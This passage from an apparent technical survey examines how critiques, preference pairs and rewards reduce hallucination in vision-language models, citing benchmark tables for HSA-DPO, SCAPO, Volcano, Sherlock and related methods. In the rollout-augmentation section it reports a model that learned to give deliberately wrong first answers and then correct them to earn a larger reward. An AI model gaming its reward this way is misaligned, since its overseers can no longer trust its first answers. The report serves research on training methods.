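They first collected feedback from GPT-4 and GPT-4V on individual sentences. For image descriptions, GPT-4 received a text list of the objects in the image, from the Visual Genome dataset. For answers to reasoning questions, GPT-4V looked at the image itself. Xiao and colleagues used this feedback to train a smaller model, the detector, and then built the pairs in three steps:

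1. The detector goes through a response sentence by sentence. For each hallucination it writes the type (object, attribute or relationship), the reason, a severity from 1 to 3, and a reason for the severity.
2. A second model, LLaVA-1.5-13B, receives the response and the detector's report and rewrites the response without the errors.
3. The rewritten response becomes the preferred one and the original becomes the rejected one.

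Here is what the detector might write about an invented description of the berry photograph.

| Sentence | Detector's report | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| A red pot stands on a table. | Attribute: the pot is silver, and the berries are red. | 1 |
| It is full of berries. | No hallucination | 0 |
| A spoon lies beside it. | Object: there is no spoon in the image. | 3 |
| The table is wooden. | No hallucination | 0 |

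The average over all sentences gives the response's severity, $S = (1+0+3+0)/4 = 1$. With $y$ as the rewritten response and $\hat{y}$ as the original, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{HSA}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - S \log \frac{\pi_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\hat{y} \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

When $S = 1$, this is ordinary DPO. Without the spoon sentence, $S$ would be 1/3, and at the start of training the push against the rejected response would be a third as strong as in DPO. Averaging prevents a response from getting a high severity just because it is long, but it also dilutes serious errors. For example, one major hallucination in a ten-sentence response gives $S = 0.3$.

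The rewriter receives the whole report, but the policy receives only the two responses and $S$. The policy still gets the right colour, because "silver" appears in the preferred response, and it gets the location indirectly, from where the two texts differ. The error type is lost, and so is the explanation that the berries are the red things in the picture, unless the rewriter includes it. Severity is reduced to one number for the whole response, which doesn't show that the spoon was the more serious mistake.

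When a response invents an object, such as a spoon that isn't in the image, there is no correct object to replace it with, so the natural correction is to delete it. Training on many pairs with such deletions may teach the policy to mention less.

Xiao and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time, using LLaVA-1.5 as the policy.

| Training | Object HalBench, responses with a hallucination | AMBER Hal | AMBER Cover |
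|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3% | 36.4% | 51.0% |
| HSA-DPO | 5.3% | 13.4% | 47.3% |
| Same pairs, ordinary DPO | 6.7% | 15.5% | 47.8% |
| Coarse feedback from GPT-4V | 17.0% | 27.3% | 53.6% |
| Rewriting without the detector's report | 42.1% | 32.4% | 52.1% |

The detector's report made by far the largest difference. When the rewriter had to find the errors itself, the resulting pairs barely helped. This is good evidence that a written critique can help a model that reads it, in this case the rewriter. It doesn't show that the explanations helped, because removing the report also removed the detector's judgement of which sentences were wrong. Xiao and colleagues did not test a rewriter that was told only which sentences were wrong, which would have separated the effect of the explanations from that of the judgement.

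The severity weight added little, since the gap between 6.7% and 5.3% is about four captions on a 300-image benchmark. Coverage fell by 3.7 points with HSA-DPO but rose with the coarse feedback, which removed far fewer hallucinations. The trained model improved less on relations and actions than on objects and counts, which Xiao and colleagues attribute partly to a shortage of relationship errors in the preference pairs.

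The pipeline produced 16,000 pairs for $600, compared with an estimated $4,800 for human annotation, but the detector's mistakes carry over into the pairs. On a hand-labelled test set, the detector correctly classified 87.3% of segments as hallucinated or not. Its accuracy fell to 74.3% when it also had to name the type of hallucination.

### Checking the pairs

A rewriter can leave the original error in place, add a new one or remove something true. In *Beyond Seeing*, Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad (2026) checked 8,386 preference pairs released by the HSA-DPO project. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and GPT-4o-mini judged from the image whether the preferred response was clearly better grounded, kept the essential correct content and added no important hallucination. A pair passed if either model approved it.

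When both judge models rejected a pair, LLaVA-1.5-7B rewrote the preferred response with their reasons in its prompt, and GPT-4.1-mini checked the rewrite. Together, the judges rejected 568 pairs (6.8%). When Alqahtani and colleagues added two worked examples to the judges' instructions, this rose to 1,254 (15.0%), so the judged quality of a pair depends heavily on those instructions.

They also changed how severity enters the loss. If $\Delta$ is the bracketed difference in ordinary DPO without the factor $\beta$, their loss is

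$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta - \lambda S/3]\big), \qquad \beta = 0.1,\ \lambda = 0.5$$

A more severe error requires a wider gap between the two responses for the loss to fall to the same level. But with these settings, even the maximum severity of 3 shifts the argument of $\sigma$ by only 0.05. This makes the gradient about 2.5% larger at the start of training, so severity has very little influence on what the model learns.

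| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Training pairs | Object HalBench | AMBER Hal | AMBER Cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | none | 53.0% | 35.9% | 51.7% |
| Ordinary DPO | 8,386 | 37.7% | 25.2% | 49.9% |
| HSA-DPO | 8,386 | 38.0% | 25.1% | 50.0% |
| Checked pairs, severity margin | 8,062 | 36.0% | 25.5% | 49.6% |
| Same, with examples for the judges | 7,874 | 40.3% | 26.9% | 50.4% |

Checking the pairs produced no consistent gain, and the model trained with the stricter check had the worst hallucination rates of the four trained models. The differences are small and each model was trained only once, so they could be due to chance. The checked versions also differ from the others in both their data and their loss, so an improvement from one change could hide harm from the other.

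The comparison between ordinary DPO and HSA-DPO is cleaner because both used the same pairs, and it shows no benefit from accounting for severity. Xiao and colleagues had found only a small benefit. Their hallucination rate of 5.3% is not directly comparable with the 38.0% here because the training settings and evaluation protocols differ.

The *Beyond Seeing* code also includes an optional critic to help build training data. The critic comments on a rewritten response, and a model then revises the response under a separate prompt. Alqahtani and colleagues did not use the critic in their reported experiments. Even with it switched on, the policy would train on the revised response, not on the comments.

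### Counting differences between two captions

Preference pairs fix the training text in advance, but reinforcement learning needs a judge that can find errors in captions the policy has just generated. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) uses Gemini 3 Pro as the judge. The policy is Qwen3-VL-32B, which the researchers first fine-tuned on long captions generated by Gemini.

For each image, the judge receives the policy's caption and a reference caption, also written by Gemini. It lists the differences between the captions and checks each one against the image. The reference helps the judge find details to check, but it can be wrong too. In the invented example below, the policy wrote "A red pot full of berries on a table", and the reference is "A silver pot full of red berries on a wooden table, with a spoon". The table in the photograph is wooden, and there is no spoon.

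| Point of difference | Error in the policy's caption | Error in the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Colour of the pot | False colour, severity 3 | None |
| Material of the table | Omission, severity 2 | None |
| Spoon | None | Invented object, severity 3 |

The judge also writes an explanation of each error, but the reward uses only the severities. Severities 1, 2 and 3 count as 1, 1.25 and 1.6. The policy's error total is $E_A = 1.6 + 1.25 = 2.85$, the reference's is $E_B = 1.6$, and the number of differences is $D = 3$. The researchers tried two rewards:

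$$R_{\text{actor}} = 1 - \frac{E_A}{1.6\,D} \qquad\qquad R_{\text{rel}} = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{E_A - E_B}{1.6\,D}$$

The actor-only reward, which counts only the policy's errors, is 0.41 here. The relative reward, which compares those errors with the reference's, is 0.37. If the judge finds no differences, the caption gets a neutral reward, because a vague caption might otherwise score perfectly by giving the judge nothing to dispute.

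The policy could also avoid errors by hedging ("a red or silver pot"). The judge counts a hedge as an error when the image is clear, and a program cuts the reward by about 10% for each hedging phrase beyond one per 90 words. Without the program's penalty, hedging phrases were about twice as common.

GRPO still receives only one number per caption, so the last step discards the location of each error. Any gain over an ordinary rating must therefore come from how the judge arrives at that number.

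To measure that gain, the researchers trained two more policies using the same images and judge, this time asking the judge for a single score from 0 to 10. Both cut hallucination quickly, but their captions became much shorter and left out more of the image. The table shows F1 scores on CAPability, a separate captioning benchmark that combines accuracy with thoroughness.

| Reward | Average | Object counts | Spatial relations |
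|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 69.5 | 44.1 | 57.9 |
| Single score, judge sees no reference | 65.8 | 31.1 | 55.6 |
| Single score, judge sees the reference | 67.9 | 37.0 | 57.2 |
| Claim differences, actor-only | 69.3 | 45.6 | 59.0 |
| Claim differences, relative | 71.5 | 49.8 | 64.2 |

Listing the differences first clearly worked better than asking for a score directly. It also let the researchers adjust the balance between accuracy and coverage by weighting errors by severity. When all severities counted equally, captions from models trained with the relative reward averaged 2.18 hallucinations and 0.49 missing facts. When severities 2 and 3 counted as 1.5 and 2, hallucinations fell to 1.32 but missing facts rose to 0.92.

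The single-score policies may have become cautious partly because the judge's instructions were to penalize hallucination more than omission, but didn't specify how much more. VCap, described above, raised coverage with a response-level reward that scored completeness separately. So the main benefit of listing claims may be that it sets an explicit penalty for omissions.

The judge, Gemini, is also a source of uncertainty. Three experts checked about 300 of its labels and agreed with 87%. Gemini's counts of hallucinations per caption correlated only moderately with GPT-5.2's (a rank correlation of 0.54), and the correlation for missing facts was lower (0.33). Gemini was the judge in both training and the hallucination test, so a policy could have learned to avoid only the errors Gemini detects. The CAPability results are useful because they don't rely on that test.

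### Rewarding each clause separately

In *Beyond Saying Less*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept rewards tied to specific parts of a response during the policy update. Their method, SCAPO, splits a response into clauses and rewards the tokens of each clause according to the objects named in it.

Checking the objects requires labels for absent objects as well as present ones. If an image has no label for "spoon", the annotators may have seen no spoon or may not have looked for one. Long and colleagues therefore built DOPA, a dataset that records whether each of 160 kinds of object is present in each of 5,000 COCO images. Qwen3.6-27B labelled the images. People then checked random samples of 30 images per label and revised the model's instructions until a fresh sample contained no errors. During training, a program looks up the objects in DOPA, so no judge model has to run.

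With the published settings, the reward for a clause is

$$r = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if it names any absent object} \\ -0.1 & \text{if it names no object in the vocabulary} \\ +1 & \text{if it names a present object for the first time} \\ 0 & \text{if it only repeats present objects} \end{cases}$$

where the first condition takes priority. This reward serves directly as the advantage for every token in the clause, with no comparison to other responses.

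In the caption "A silver pot full of red berries on a table, with a spoon", the words up to "table" get +1 and "with a spoon" gets −1, assuming "table" and "spoon" are in the vocabulary. In the GRPO example above, every word of this caption got −1.

Long and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with SCAPO and with three response-level methods, GRPO, DAPO and Dr. GRPO, all using the DOPA labels. They scored each model on AMBER by the harmonic mean of coverage and the share of mentioned objects that are present in the image. The original model scored 76.5, and SCAPO raised this to 82.8. The response-level methods lowered it to between 61.1 and 69.9 because the models had learned to describe less.

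The separate figures show where SCAPO's improvement came from. The last column can be calculated from the other two, because the same images contain the same number of real objects before and after training.

| Labels used for the test | Share of mentioned objects that are absent | Coverage | Change in absent objects per caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMBER | 4.9% → 4.8% | 64.0% → 73.2% | about +12% |
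| COCO | 15.1% → 13.4% | 64.3% → 73.7% | about 0% |
| DOPA | 11.8% → 9.4% | 50.5% → 69.6% | about +7% |

SCAPO mainly taught the model to mention more of the objects in an image. The share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated fell, but a typical caption contained as many hallucinated objects as before, or slightly more. That counts as less hallucination only for a user who cares about the reliability of each statement rather than the number of errors in a caption.

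SCAPO did better on a test that wasn't limited to a fixed list of objects, in which a judge model split detailed descriptions into individual claims and checked each one. The untrained model's descriptions contained an average of 41.6 claims, compared with 31.7 after training with GRPO and 24.3 with DAPO. After training with SCAPO, they contained about as many as the untrained model's, and a higher share were correct.

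Long and colleagues also varied how finely they assigned the reward. A response-level penalty for hallucination cut the hallucinated share to 4%, but coverage fell sharply. A response-level reward for the combined score raised coverage, but the hallucinated share rose to 17%. Rewarding individual objects made training unstable and raised both coverage and the hallucinated share. Rewarding individual clauses gave the best balance, perhaps because a clause is long enough to express a complete claim but short enough to contain few others.

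This differs from the InstructBLIP experiment above, in which a response-level reward for precision and recall greatly reduced hallucination and barely changed recall. InstructBLIP started with many more obvious errors, so a coarse signal may have been enough to remove them. Besides where it applies the reward, SCAPO also differs from the response-level methods in using different reward terms and making no comparison within a group. One of these differences seems to matter little, because when Long and colleagues let correct objects offset false ones within a clause, the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench stayed at 33.3%, compared with 39.6% for the untrained model.

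SCAPO's gain in AMBER coverage also depended on the labels. With COCO's labels instead of DOPA's, coverage rose only from 64.0% to 66.1%, because the program could check about half as many objects in each response.

However, DOPA has no labels for colours, numbers or positions. If the pot in "A red pot full of berries on a table" is actually another colour, SCAPO would still give +1 to every word, including "red", because the caption names a real table and no absent object. A judge like Gemini in *ClaimDiff-RL* can recognize the wrong colour, but GRPO then spreads the penalty over the whole caption. Rewarding "table" and penalizing "red" in the same clause would require both an open-ended judge and rewards for units smaller than a clause.

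## Training a model to critique and revise its own answers

The methods above discard the critique's wording and train the policy on scores or pairs, whereas Volcano keeps the wording. In Volcano, a single model writes a critique of its own answer, reads it and rewrites the answer. Most later work on visual self-correction keeps the rewriting but drops the written critique, so comparing that work with Volcano gives some idea of how much the words contribute.

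### Volcano's loop

Lee and colleagues use a single model for four jobs, each with its own prompt. The model first answers the question about the image. It then goes through up to three rounds of the following steps:

1. **Critique.** The model receives the image, the question and its current answer, and writes feedback on the answer.
2. **Revise.** It receives the same material plus the feedback, and writes a new answer.
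3. **Choose.** It receives the image, the question and both answers, labeled A and B, and replies with a letter. If it picks the new answer, that becomes the current one and another round begins. If it picks the old one, the loop ends.

The order of A and B is random because models can favor whichever option comes first. The input at the third step does not include the critique.

When asked the color of the pot, Volcano first answers "red". It then generates a critique that corrects this to silver, revises its answer to "silver", and selects the revision over the original. A second round would begin with a critique of "silver". If the model keeps that answer, the run ends after seven calls, one for the first answer and three for each round. The shortest possible run takes four calls and the longest takes ten.

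Volcano takes 5.8 seconds per answer on average, compared with 2.7 seconds for LLaVA-1.5, the model it was built from. It takes only about twice as long despite making at least four model calls per answer, partly because the call that chooses between the original and revised answers outputs a single letter.

### Critiques from a model that could not see

Volcano's training questions come from the instruction data used for LLaVA-RLHF. The 7B model from that project, before its RLHF stage, generated the answers, and GPT-3.5 wrote critiques of them.

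GPT-3.5 could not process images, so it received captions, a list of objects, the question, the model's answer and the dataset's reference answer. It could therefore identify a visual detail, such as a pot's silver color, only if one of those texts included it. It was prompted to explain why the model's answer was imperfect and how to improve it, and to accept synonyms as correct.

Lee and colleagues also told GPT-3.5 to rely on the image details instead of the gold answer. Volcano has no gold answer when it is being used, so training it on critiques that just repeated one would teach it to assert corrections without finding them in the image. Where a dataset had no object list, they gave GPT-3.5 only the caption instead of using an object detector, because the detector's mistakes would have ended up in the critiques.

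No model wrote the revisions. The gold answer served as the target. If $y$ is the first answer, $F$ the critique and $y^*$ the gold answer, each example trains the model to lower

$$-\log \pi(F \mid I, x, y) \;-\; \log \pi(y^* \mid I, x, y, F)$$

This is ordinary supervised training, with no reward or preference label. Lee and colleagues mixed these examples with LLaVA-1.5's usual instruction data.

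The second term only indirectly rewards the model for using the critique. If the critique mentions silver, the model can easily use it to predict the gold answer, but it can also lower the loss by ignoring the critique and answering from the image. The feedback data contains no examples of the choice. Volcano probably learned to make it from LLaVA-1.5's instruction data, since the prompt for the choice uses that project's multiple-choice format.

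### What the final choice contributes

Lee and colleagues tested parts of the loop separately on MMHal-Bench. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

| 7B model | Hallucination rate | Answers out of 96 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 55% | 53 | 2.42 |
| Volcano, first answer only | 52% | 50 | 2.45 |
| Volcano, critique and revision without the choice | 56% | 54 | 2.33 |
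| Volcano, one round with the choice | 51% | 49 | 2.54 |
| Volcano, up to three rounds with the choice | 49% | 47 | 2.60 |

Training on critiques and revisions may have improved the first answers slightly. But when the model always replaced its first answer with the revision, the revisions introduced more hallucinated answers than they removed. Revising helped only when the model could reject a revision. One round then left one fewer hallucinated answer than the first answers alone, and later rounds removed two more.

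In Volcano's final step, the model compares two answers and outputs one letter to mark its preference, without giving an explanation or seeing the critique. That letter carries one bit of information, the same as the label on a DPO pair. Volcano therefore uses the critique to produce an alternative answer, and the one-bit preference to decide whether to keep it. Lee and colleagues conclude that telling a right answer from a wrong one is easier for the model than producing the right answer at first.

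If so, the alternative might not need a critique. The natural control would be to sample a second answer in the ordinary way and let the model choose between the two. The ablations don't include this control, so they can't show that critiques produce better alternatives than resampling does. The differences are also small, at three to seven answers out of 96. Using the same questions in every row removes only some of the noise.

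Lee and colleagues also compare Volcano with LURE and Woodpecker, two systems that revise answers without a written critique. LURE and Woodpecker had hallucination rates of 58% and 54%, which Lee and colleagues take as evidence that specific feedback is crucial. But both systems use different underlying models from Volcano, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the critique.

On POPE, whose 9,000 questions allow a more precise comparison, Volcano 7B's overall accuracy was 88.2%, against 86.9% for LLaVA-1.5 7B. The published accuracies and "yes" rates imply that recall rose from about 79% to 83%, but that the share of absent objects the model wrongly affirmed unexpectedly rose too, from 5.7% to 7.0%. The accuracy gain therefore came from recognizing more of the objects that were present, not from reducing hallucination. This is the opposite of the usual drift towards saying less.

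### Critiques from another model

A model that misperceives an object may repeat the mistake when it criticizes its own answer. *Critic-V* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) uses a reasoner to answer and a separate critic to comment on the answer. The reasoner then answers again with the comment in its prompt. The critic is a Qwen2-VL-7B model trained with DPO to prefer critiques that identify errors accurately.

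The reasoner's weights never change, although the paper presents the method as reinforcement learning with a critique in place of a scalar reward. Each "update" adds text to the reasoner's prompt, so the critique is test-time feedback and its effect ends with the conversation.

The critic was tested with three reasoners on eight benchmarks of reasoning and general visual question answering. For a Qwen2-VL-7B reasoner, accuracy on the mathematical benchmark MathVista rose from 61.4% to 73.2%. Its accuracy on MMStar, a general benchmark, fell from 60.7% to 56.2%, the only drop in the 24 comparisons. When the critic had not been trained with DPO, MathVista accuracy reached only 63.4%, and accuracy on MMT-Bench, another general benchmark, fell from 60.4% to 57.8%. Most of the MathVista gain therefore depended on training the critic with DPO.

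None of the eight benchmarks tests for hallucination. The critic can catch errors such as a faulty calculation or a wrong fact, like naming Portland as the capital of Oregon. The paper argues that scalar rewards lack the depth reasoning needs, but none of its experiments gives the reasoner a score instead of the critique.

In *Fine-Grained Generative Hallucination Detection and Correction for Aerial Image Captioning* (2026), a detector predicts which parts of a caption are hallucinated, and a language model rewrites the caption without access to the image. Using the detector's predictions, the open-weight model Gemma-4-26B lowered CHAIR per object from 7.04% to 2.71%. When the rewriter received the true list of errors, the best result was 0.79%, so most of the remaining hallucination seems to come from imperfect detection rather than rewriting. But a rewriter can lower CHAIR just by deleting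 the listed objects, so these figures don't show that it can replace a wrong detail with the right one.

### Learning to use a user's feedback

Users also correct models, often over several turns. *FIRE* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2024) presents a dataset of 1.1 million conversations in which a student answers and a teacher comments on the answers. The topics include captions, charts, documents and mathematics. GPT-4V wrote the first 100,000 conversations, playing both roles. Two LLaVA-NeXT models trained on these, one as student and one as teacher, then produced another million.

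The final student model, FIRE-LLaVA, learns to predict each answer after the first from the earlier answers and feedback. During testing, a teacher model gives feedback for up to five turns and counts an answer as correct if it scores at least 8 out of 10.

| Student | Correct on the first turn | Correct after five turns |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B, untrained on feedback | 46.6% | 59.4% |
| FIRE-LLaVA-8B | 49.6% | 69.2% |

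Training increased the gain over five turns from 12.8 to 19.6 points, but improved first answers by only three points. The student mainly learned to make better use of feedback. This is useful in a conversation where the user corrects mistakes, but does little for a user who doesn't notice them.

The teacher also has the correct answer in its input, so its comments can include information that the student could not have found. In one geometry example, the teacher comments that the student has mistaken a rhombus's diagonals for its sides. Each piece of feedback includes both a score and comments, so FIRE's results can't be used to separate their effects. FIRE tests general question answering and reasoning, and does not measure hallucination separately.

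### Rewarding the revision

*SC-Captioner* (Zhang, Zeng et al., 2025) trains captioning models to revise without any critique. The model writes a caption $y_1$ in response to an instruction $x_1$, then receives a fixed second instruction $x_2$ to correct the caption and writes $y_2$. A program extracts the objects, attributes and relations from both captions and compares the changes with a human-corrected reference caption.

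Suppose the first caption is "A red pot full of berries on a table, with a spoon" and the second is "A silver pot full of red berries on a table". Removing the spoon and adding the silver color both earn a bonus. Removing the table would have incurred a penalty, as would adding a fork. The program combines these into a single reward $R$, and training minimizes

$$-R \log \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid I, x_1, y_1, x_2) + \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_1 \mid I, x_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid I, x_1)}$$

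The first term makes good revisions more likely and bad ones less likely. The second keeps the first caption close to what the starting model would write. The table gives results for Qwen2-VL-7B on 500 detailed captions. Recall is the share of objects in the reference caption that the model also mentions.

| Training | Object precision, first → revised | Object recall, first → revised |
|---|---|---|
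| None | 83.7% → 83.6% | 56.8% → 56.1% |
| Fine-tuning on the reference captions | 80.0% → 80.5% | 62.7% → 62.2% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 79.9% → 78.8% | 64.9% → 65.4% |
| Fine-tuning, then SC-Captioner | 80.5% → 80.2% | 64.5% → 66.0% |

Asking the untrained model to correct itself did not help. DPO, with the reference caption as the preferred revision and the model's own revision as the rejected one, led the model to make many more edits but lowered precision. SC-Captioner made better edits, and revision also raised the share of correct answers to questions about relations from 29.1% to 30.5%.

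Even so, SC-Captioner's revisions mostly added missing content. Precision fell slightly, so the revised captions were no less prone to object hallucination than the originals. The balance between precision and recall depended on the reward. Without the penalty for wrong edits, the revised captions had 77.5% precision and 67.6% recall.

*From Denoising to Refining* (2025) fine-tunes a diffusion model, which refines a whole text over several steps, on its own drafts and an expert model's corrections of them. The training concentrates on the corrected parts, so the model isn't penalized for errors that the expert missed.

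### Self-correction in visual reasoning

To test whether models trained to reason step by step notice their own mistakes, Ding and Zhang (2025), in *Sherlock*, inserted an error into a model's reasoning and let it continue. Signs of reconsideration, such as "wait" or "however", appeared in about a tenth of the responses or fewer, and only around half of those reached the right answer. Asking two such models to revise complete answers slightly lowered their average accuracy. A third model's average fell from 63.4% to 48.2%, probably because the request didn't fit the conversation format it was trained on.

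Sherlock, built on Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, learns revision in three stages. The first is supervised. Given a good response $Y^w$ and a worse one $Y^l$, and an instruction $t$ to correct it, the model lowers

$$-\log \pi(Y^w \mid I, x) - \log \pi(Y^w \mid I, x, Y^l, t)$$

The second term resembles Volcano's revision loss with the critique replaced by a fixed instruction. The next stage uses preference pairs whose reasoning diverges partway through. The worse ending is generated from a noisy version of the image. The model learns to revise only from the point of divergence, which leaves the correct early steps unchanged. In the last stage, the model revises each of its answers to unlabeled questions three times. If all three revisions agree, the final one becomes the preferred response in a new pair.

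The trained model averaged 64.1% on eight benchmarks with its first answers and 65.4% after three revisions. Its score rose more on HallusionBench, the only hallucination test among them, from 48.7% to 51.2%. Ding and Zhang also gave the model critiques from other models, and compared both approaches with a majority vote over eight separate answers.

| What followed Sherlock's first answer | Average of eight benchmarks | HallusionBench |
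|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.1% | 48.7% |
| Critique by LLaVA-Critic | 62.9% | 45.9% |
| Critique by Critic-V | 63.2% | 47.0% |
| Critique by Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64.9% | 48.6% |
| Majority vote over eight answers | 65.1% | 49.3% |
| Three revisions without a critique | 65.4% | 51.2% |

Revision lowered HallusionBench accuracy with all three critics, though by only 0.1 points with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The majority vote, which uses no feedback, nearly matched self-correction on the overall average but took about twice as long. The vote is close to the control missing from Volcano, and its result suggests that part of the benefit of a revision loop comes from having several attempts.

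The comparison puts critiques at some disadvantage because Sherlock had learned to revise in response to a fixed instruction rather than written comments. Ding and Zhang also suspect that the weaker critics could not follow Sherlock's long reasoning. A model trained on critiques, as Volcano was, might use them better. Still, the results show that a model can learn to correct some visual errors without a written description of them.

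Learning to revise can also improve a model's first answers, and may have done so for Volcano. Adding Sherlock's revision term to ordinary fine-tuning on the same 20,000 examples raised average first-answer accuracy from 62.0% to 62.8%. This small gain did not extend to hallucination, since accuracy on HallusionBench was 47.9% without the term and 47.6% with it.

### When the reward favors a wrong first answer

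Self-correction is hard to teach with reinforcement learning because successful corrections are rare. *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* (Ding, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found that even when the prompt encouraged revision, fewer than 1% of rollouts turned a wrong answer into a right one. Most revisions kept the first answer.

One remedy is to give a larger reward for corrections. Ding and colleagues tested a reward of 1 when the model corrected a wrong first answer, 0.75 when both answers were right, 0 when both were wrong and −0.25 when it changed a right answer to a wrong one. After about 200 training steps, the model began giving wrong first answers even when its reasoning was correct, and then fixing them. This raised its reward from 0.75 to 1, but training became unstable and the model's reasoning eventually got worse.

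Octopus creates more examples of correction by recombining rollouts. Eight two-part responses to a question contain eight first attempts and eight second attempts, which can be paired in 64 ways. If some attempts are right and others wrong, many of these pairs show a successful correction. The first phase of training updates only the second attempt and uses a KL penalty to keep the first close to the starting model. This removes most of the incentive to produce a wrong first attempt in order to correct it. SC-Captioner's loss has the same structure.

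Octopus raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B by 9.5 points across seven benchmarks. It beat the best reinforcement learning baseline by one point, with 28% less training time per step. Its training and reward use reasoning questions with checkable answers, so the result doesn't show that the method would reduce hallucination in captions.

### Second looks without training

Some correction methods use neither written critique nor training. *Self-Correcting Decoding with Generative Feedback for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2025) uses an image generator to turn a model's first description into a picture. If the description mentions a red pot, the new picture will probably show one. As the model writes a second description, the method compares the model's next-token predictions for the original picture and the generated one. It combines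 the predictions where they agree, but where they differ sharply, it shifts the result away from the prediction based on the generated picture.

For LLaVA-1.5, this lowered CHAIR per response from 26.2% to 18.4% and raised object recall from 58.5% to 62.7% in captions of up to 64 tokens. It took about four times as long as ordinary generation. In *Toward More Reliable Artificial Intelligence*, Sanogo and Ardiccioni (2025) instead have a frozen Qwen2.5-VL-7B re-examine cropped regions of the image when its answer seems uncertain, and report that its hallucination rate fell by 9.8 percentage points. Both results show that a revision loop can reduce hallucination by making the model check the image again, whatever form the feedback takes, but neither shows that critiques are useless.

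### Revising only during training

All these loops add time to every answer. In *Re3Cap*, Jia, Dong and colleagues (2026) use written guidance to improve captions during training, then remove both the guidance and the revision step.

The guidance comes from a database of captioned images. For each training image, the method retrieves captions of similar-looking images and, separately, captions that resemble the model's own. Content that recurs only in the first set suggests an omission, and content that recurs only in the second suggests a hallucination. For example, the model may have hallucinated a spoon if captions like its own mention spoons but captions of similar images do not. This evidence is indirect, since two similar kitchens can contain different things.

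The model uses this guidance to revise its caption, and a reward function scores the revision. The model samples the revision $c'$ from $\pi(c' \mid I, x, c, f)$, where $c$ is the first caption and $f$ is the guidance, but training adjusts $\pi(c' \mid I, x)$, which leaves out both. The update corrects for the difference between the two distributions because $c'$ was not sampled from the one being trained. The model thus becomes more likely to write a high-scoring caption without help, even if it previously needed help to write it.

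Jia and colleagues compared this with GRPO under several reward functions. On COCO-LN500, a set of 500 captioned photographs, their method improved accuracy on questions about relations by an average of 8.64% over GRPO. The method adds natural-language guidance to the scalar reward. The guidance changes which captions the model tries, and the reward determines which of them it learns from. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using language, though, because the guidance also includes information from the database that GRPO doesn't use.

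## Training on written feedback through conditioning and distillation

In Re3Cap, written guidance affects the weights even though the finished model never receives it. Neither a sentence such as "The pot is silver" nor a scalar reward has a gradient with respect to the weights, but PPO and GRPO can multiply the reward by the gradient of the response's log-probability. They can't multiply by a sentence, but a critique can change the model's predictions when it is part of the input. Those predictions depend on the weights, so a loss computed from them can train the model.

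### Conditioning on a rating and a critique

In *DRESS* (2024), Chen, Sikka and colleagues applied this idea to a vision-language model with a 13-billion-parameter language model. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model answered 33,000 held-out questions, 30,000 from LLaVA's instruction data and 3,000 designed to elicit harmful answers. GPT-4 then judged the answers using COCO's captions and object boxes. One criterion, honesty, was whether an answer described things that are not in the image.

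For each answer, GPT-4 wrote a reason, a rating from 1 to 4, and a suggestion for bringing the answer closer to a reference. It then shortened the reason to a critique of 5 to 7 words. For the answer "A red pot full of berries on a table", the critique might be "Correct objects but wrong pot colour". The four ratings became the words "bad", "mediocre", "good" and "excellent".

For a first answer $y$ to question $x$ about image $I$, with rating $n$ and critique $c$, training lowers

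$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid I, x, n, c)$$

In later turns, the input also includes the earlier answers with their ratings, critiques and suggestions. Chen and colleagues created these turns by giving the model GPT-4's suggestions and having it revise its low-rated answers. The last turn is always the reference answer, labelled with the top rating.

This loss makes every answer in the data more likely, including the bad ones, but only when conditioned on its own rating and critique. For example, the model learns to associate a caption that mentions a red pot with the rating "mediocre" and a remark about colour. At inference, the prompt includes the rating "excellent" and the critique "Nice response", so the model writes the kind of answer that would have received them. It never receives a critique of the answer it is about to write.

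Chen and colleagues measured hallucination on 2,000 COCO images with two captioning prompts.

| Model | CHAIR per response, first prompt | CHAIR per response, second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 31.1% | 61.5% |
| InstructBLIP | 3.5% | 14.5% |
| BLIP-2 | 4.0% | 3.5% |
| DRESS | 3.3% | 9.8% |

DRESS did better than the other instruction-tuned models, but BLIP-2, which had no instruction tuning, did much better on the second prompt. The comparison leaves out coverage and DRESS's score before it trained on feedback, so it can't show how much the feedback helped. Chen and colleagues also trained a version on the ratings without the critiques, a more direct test discussed below.

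### How conditioning relates to reward

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, give the general form of this method for text models. They call it a feedback-conditional policy. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the model that wrote the training responses, and let $p(c \mid x, y)$ be the probability that the critic writes $c$ about response $y$. A model that learns to predict responses from their critiques approaches

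$$\pi(y \mid x, c) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; p(c \mid x, y)}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\; p(c \mid x, y')}$$

which is Bayes' rule. Suppose the original model calls the pot red 60% of the time and silver 40% of the time, and the critic writes "Accurate" about 90% of the silver-pot captions and 10% of the red-pot ones. When the prompt contains "Accurate", the trained model should write "silver" with probability 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.06), or 86%.

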